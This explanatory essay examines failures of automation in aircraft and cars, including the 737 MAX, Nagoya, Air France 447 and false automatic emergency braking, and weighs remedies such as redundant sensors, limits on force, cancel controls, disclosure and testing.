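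The FAA grounded the aircraft after the second crash and set out what Boeing had to change before the aircraft could fly again (FAA, 2020). MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The alert that the sensors disagree, which had worked only on aircraft with an optional display, is now standard. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed more training. Most importantly, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

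### Conflicting aims: Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand. At about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered a lever that starts a go-around, the manoeuvre for abandoning a landing and climbing away. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its approach path. The captain noticed and told the first officer to cancel the go-around and descend, but the first officer then switched on the autopilot, which began to fly the go-around too.

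The first officer pushed the controls forward to descend, which moved the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. The autopilot responded by tilting the stabiliser to raise the nose. The stabiliser is about three times as large as the elevator, so the harder he pushed, the more force he would need later. The switch that normally relieves this force did not work while the autopilot was on, and neither did the audible alert for stabiliser movement.

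After about 30 seconds the autopilot disconnected, but the stabiliser stayed at its nose-up limit. A stall-protection function then added thrust, which raised the nose further because the engines were below the wing. The captain took over, could not lower the nose, and tried to climb away. The aircraft pitched up to about 53 degrees, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

In most modes, pushing harder, with a force of 15 kilograms, would have disconnected the autopilot, but in the landing and go-around modes no amount of force would. Unlike ordinary soft protection, this system appeared to yield while building a larger force in the opposite direction. Its designers had assumed that pilots would not push against the autopilot for long.

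That assumption had already failed three times. In 1991, near Moscow, a similar conflict sent an Airbus A310 into four steep climbs before the crew recovered. During one climb, the nose pointed almost straight up and the speed fell to 30 knots. In 1993 Airbus recommended but did not require a modification that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applied force to the controls during a go-around. China Airlines put it off until the flight computers needed repair. French and US authorities made the change compulsory after the crash.

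The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission does not attribute the crash to the autopilot alone. The twelve causes it lists include the first officer's continued pushing, poor coordination between the pilots, unclear manuals and the lack of a direct warning about the stabiliser. The autopilot flew the go-around correctly, but neither pilot understood that it was still doing so.

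### Sudden withdrawal: Air France 447

The airspeed sensors iced up on the Air France A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the flight computers rejected the false data and withdrew the autopilot, the automatic thrust and some protections, as their designers intended. By not acting on false data, the computers avoided the kind of error that MCAS later made, but they left two startled co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with no reliable speed reading. The captain had left the cockpit to rest.

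After the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, one co-pilot raised the nose. A stall warning sounded twice, and the speed on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said they had lost the speed readings. The nose kept rising, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. French investigators blamed both the faulty speed readings and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

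When ice blocked the sensors, the pilots lost the same information as the computers. A fault that is too difficult for the automation may therefore also be difficult for the person, who starts with a worse understanding of it. The investigators found that the series of failure messages on the screen did not help the crew identify the blocked sensors or find the right procedure. They recommended studying a dedicated warning for such situations.

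A warning would still have left the pilots to fly the aircraft while they worked out what it meant. The automation could instead be withdrawn gradually. The aircraft had been cruising safely, so a computer could have held roughly the same nose angle and thrust for a short time while alerting the crew that it no longer had a reliable airspeed reading. This would be riskier during a turn or close to the ground, when safe settings may quickly become unsafe.

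### Misread surroundings: braking for nothing

A car's sensors can work perfectly while its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Many systems use neural networks, which engineers train by showing them many labelled road scenes and adjusting them until their answers match the labels. The network learns whichever patterns separate the labels in those scenes. If a dark shape with a sharp lower edge is usually a vehicle in the training scenes, the network can give a hard shadow across a bright road a high score for "vehicle".

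The network can remain confident when a scene is unfamiliar. A common design gives each category a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a shadow scores 4 for "vehicle", 1 for "road" and 0 for "sign". The percentage for "vehicle" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or 94%. The percentages add up to 100 even if none of the categories fits, so a wrong category may get a high percentage. Taking more pictures may not help, because ten pictures of the same shadow contain the same misleading pattern.

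The same software also runs in every car of a model, which can mean hundreds of thousands of cars. Unlike one driver's misjudgement, a software mistake can recur whenever any of them encounters a similar scene.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has examined several cases of unwanted braking. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) concerns two Honda models, and *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns Daimler lorries. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) covers a Hyundai recall. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an investigation of Tesla cars that braked while using cruise control or more advanced driver assistance, systems separate from the cars' emergency braking.

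| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports of a crash | Latest outcome found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda cars | About 295,000 | 475 | 3 | Further investigation opened in January 2025 |
| Daimler lorries | About 250,000 | 347 | 24, one with a death | Further investigation opened in October 2025 |
| Hyundai cars | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall in May 2026 |
| Tesla cars | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without action |

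These numbers are not comparable rates, because people and companies report incidents differently, and some of the incidents may have had other causes. Still, the harm seems to depend on how a vehicle brakes and what is behind it. Tesla drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speeds, and usually cancelled the braking with the accelerator. Most of the false activations in Daimler's lorries reduced the speed by only 5 mph, but 7% of the reports involved a crash. Minor incidents may have gone unreported, which would inflate that share.

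Tesla drivers often mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA found that some of the data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. After Tesla changed its software, reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Lorry drivers described their lorries braking near bridges and overhead signs, according to Trucking Dive.

Even a faulty system may prevent far more crashes than it causes. If 1 in 200 of the Hyundais would hit the vehicle ahead each year without automatic braking, a system that halved these crashes would prevent about 1,050 annually. The company knew of four crashes caused by unwanted braking in 18 months. Even if it had heard of only one in 20, the total would be 80. The recall was still reasonable if better software could remove most of the false braking and keep most of the benefit.

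### Loss of skill and extra risk

People who rely on automation can also become worse at working without it. In 2014, Stephen Casner and others tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Crews need these skills when the automation suddenly disconnects.

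People who perform poorly after a failure may never have learned the skill they needed, rather than lost it. In The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447*, the aviation writer Roger Rapoport argues that pilots in this position had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. More practice would help in either case, but it would be wrong to blame automation for eroding a skill the pilots never had.

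Emergency braking is unlikely to erode drivers' skills much, because it acts so rarely that they still do almost all their own braking, but it might encourage them to take more risks. In the 1980s, K. M. Aschenbrenner and B. Biehl compared Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. The two groups had similar numbers of accidents, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. Drivers also went faster with steering assistance in the simulator experiment that de Winter cites.

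Emergency braking cuts real crashes into the vehicle ahead by about half, which is the strongest evidence against a large effect from drivers taking more risks when they have the system. That figure already includes any extra risks they take. If their behavior would otherwise cause 20% more of these crashes, a system that prevented 58% of them would still cut the total by about half. The figure does not rule out an increase in other kinds of crashes, such as leaving the road on a bend.

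Riskier habits matter more when the system is unavailable. A driver who has started following other cars too closely may do the same in an older car, or when dirt blocks the camera. The driver would then have 20% more of these crashes, without the system to offset the increase.

### Independent sensors

Comparing readings from several sensors is the most direct protection against false data. It can also reduce misreadings if the sensors work differently, since a shadow that looks like a car to a camera does not reflect radar as a car would. How many rescues the system misses as a result depends on how it combines the readings. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 safe moments, and their errors are independent.

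| Rule for intervening | Dangers missed per 1,000 | False interventions per million safe moments |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor detects danger | 50 | 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors does | 2.5 | About 2,000 |
| Both of two sensors do | 98 | 1 |
| At least two of three do | 7 | 3 |

Requiring two sensors to agree nearly eliminates false interventions but almost doubles the missed dangers. A system that acts when any two of three sensors agree makes fewer errors of both kinds than one with a single sensor, but it takes more equipment.

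On the 737 MAX, the system that includes MCAS now switches off if the two sensors disagree, and pilots can fly the aircraft without it, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. The rule therefore does little harm in the case of MCAS. The same rule would be dangerous for an emergency brake, because a driver looking at a phone would lose it when they needed it most.

Redundant sensors are also hard to make independent. The A330 had three airspeed probes, but ice affected them together, so comparing them could only show that the data were unreliable. Two cameras that run the same software may misread a shadow in the same way.

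### Limits on force and duration

A limit makes any unwanted intervention less harmful, whatever caused it. It would have helped most in the MAX crashes, where repeated commands built up until the pilots could not counter them. A limit on how far the autopilot could move the stabiliser against the pilot would also have helped at Nagoya. Limits do not help when the automation disconnects.

When an automated system brakes a car by mistake, the car behind may hit it. Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, the first brakes at 7 m/s² until it stops, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to start braking equally hard. The second car needs a gap of 42 metres to avoid a collision. If the false braking lasts only one second, a gap of about 11 metres is enough.

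The same limit makes the system less effective when the danger is real. In the earlier example of an obstacle 80 metres ahead, unlimited braking stops the car in time without the driver's help. One second of braking only slows it to 75 km/h, and the driver must brake the rest of the way. A driver who starts braking within 1.8 seconds of feeling the first jolt still stops in time, but one who has fainted hits the obstacle at 75 km/h. It might be better to limit the braking only when another vehicle is close behind or the computer's detection of the danger is less certain.

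### A clear way to cancel

A clear way to cancel the machine's action helps most when that action conflicts with what the person is trying to do, as at Nagoya. It also helps when the machine receives false data or misreads its surroundings, if there is time to use it. Tesla's drivers had time because the unwanted braking was fairly gentle and pressing the accelerator was an obvious response.

When the Nagoya and Ethiopian crews switched off the automation, the aircraft remained badly out of trim because switching it off did not reverse what it had already done. A cancel control should therefore also return the aircraft to a state the pilot can manage, or the automation should never move it so far from that state.

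If people can cancel an automatic intervention, they will sometimes cancel one they need. If automatic braking would prevent 940 of 1,000 crashes but 3% of drivers cancel it by mistake, it prevents about 28 fewer. Requiring a more deliberate action to cancel reduces this number but leaves less time to stop a false intervention. The right balance depends on how common and how harmful each mistake is, so a brake and an autopilot may need different controls.

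### Telling operators how the system works

Pilots and drivers can't correct a system they don't know about. Boeing sent all 737 MAX operators information about MCAS after the Lion Air crash and four months before the Ethiopian crash. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

Disclosure helps most when the automation's aims conflict with the person's or when it suddenly withdraws, because the person then has to understand what it is doing or has stopped doing. Disclosure doesn't directly prevent any rescues, though people who learn about a system's faults may switch it off. It is the weakest of these remedies in an emergency. The A300's manual already warned pilots about pushing against the autopilot, and the Ethiopian crew crashed despite the information Boeing had sent out. Knowledge from a manual helps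 only if a frightened person can recall it in seconds, which usually takes practice in a simulator.

### Testing for false interventions

Besides testing whether a system acts when it should, designers need to test whether it intervenes wrongly and whether people can cope when it does. These tests can reveal when a system misreads its surroundings. They can also reveal problems with false data and conflicting aims if testers reproduce the whole failure. Boeing's simulator tests showed that pilots could handle an unexpected stabiliser movement, but did not show that they could identify it amid several alarms.

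The US standard for emergency braking includes two tests for false activation, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked vehicles. A car could pass both and still brake for a shadow or a bridge. More testing on ordinary roads would help, but it could easily miss rare faults. If the recalled Hyundais had averaged 10,000 km each, their owners made one report for every 11 million km. At that rate, 20 test cars driving 100,000 km each would have about an 84% chance of finding nothing.

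The fault was probably much more common than reported, because Hyundai's own staff reproduced it twice in a week once they were looking for it. Hyundai's software was set to react early to possible crashes, and the remedy makes it react closer to when drivers expect. The updated software may therefore prevent fewer crashes, but the recall report does not estimate how many fewer. A manufacturer could measure the difference by running both versions on recordings of the same real emergencies and counting the crashes that only the old version would have prevented.

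Longer testing before sale also means fewer rescues, since people drive without the system in the meantime. Manufacturers can shorten the delay by continuing to look for faults after sale, as long as they take complaints seriously. Many Honda owners who complained of unwanted braking said that dealers could not reproduce it or told them it was normal.
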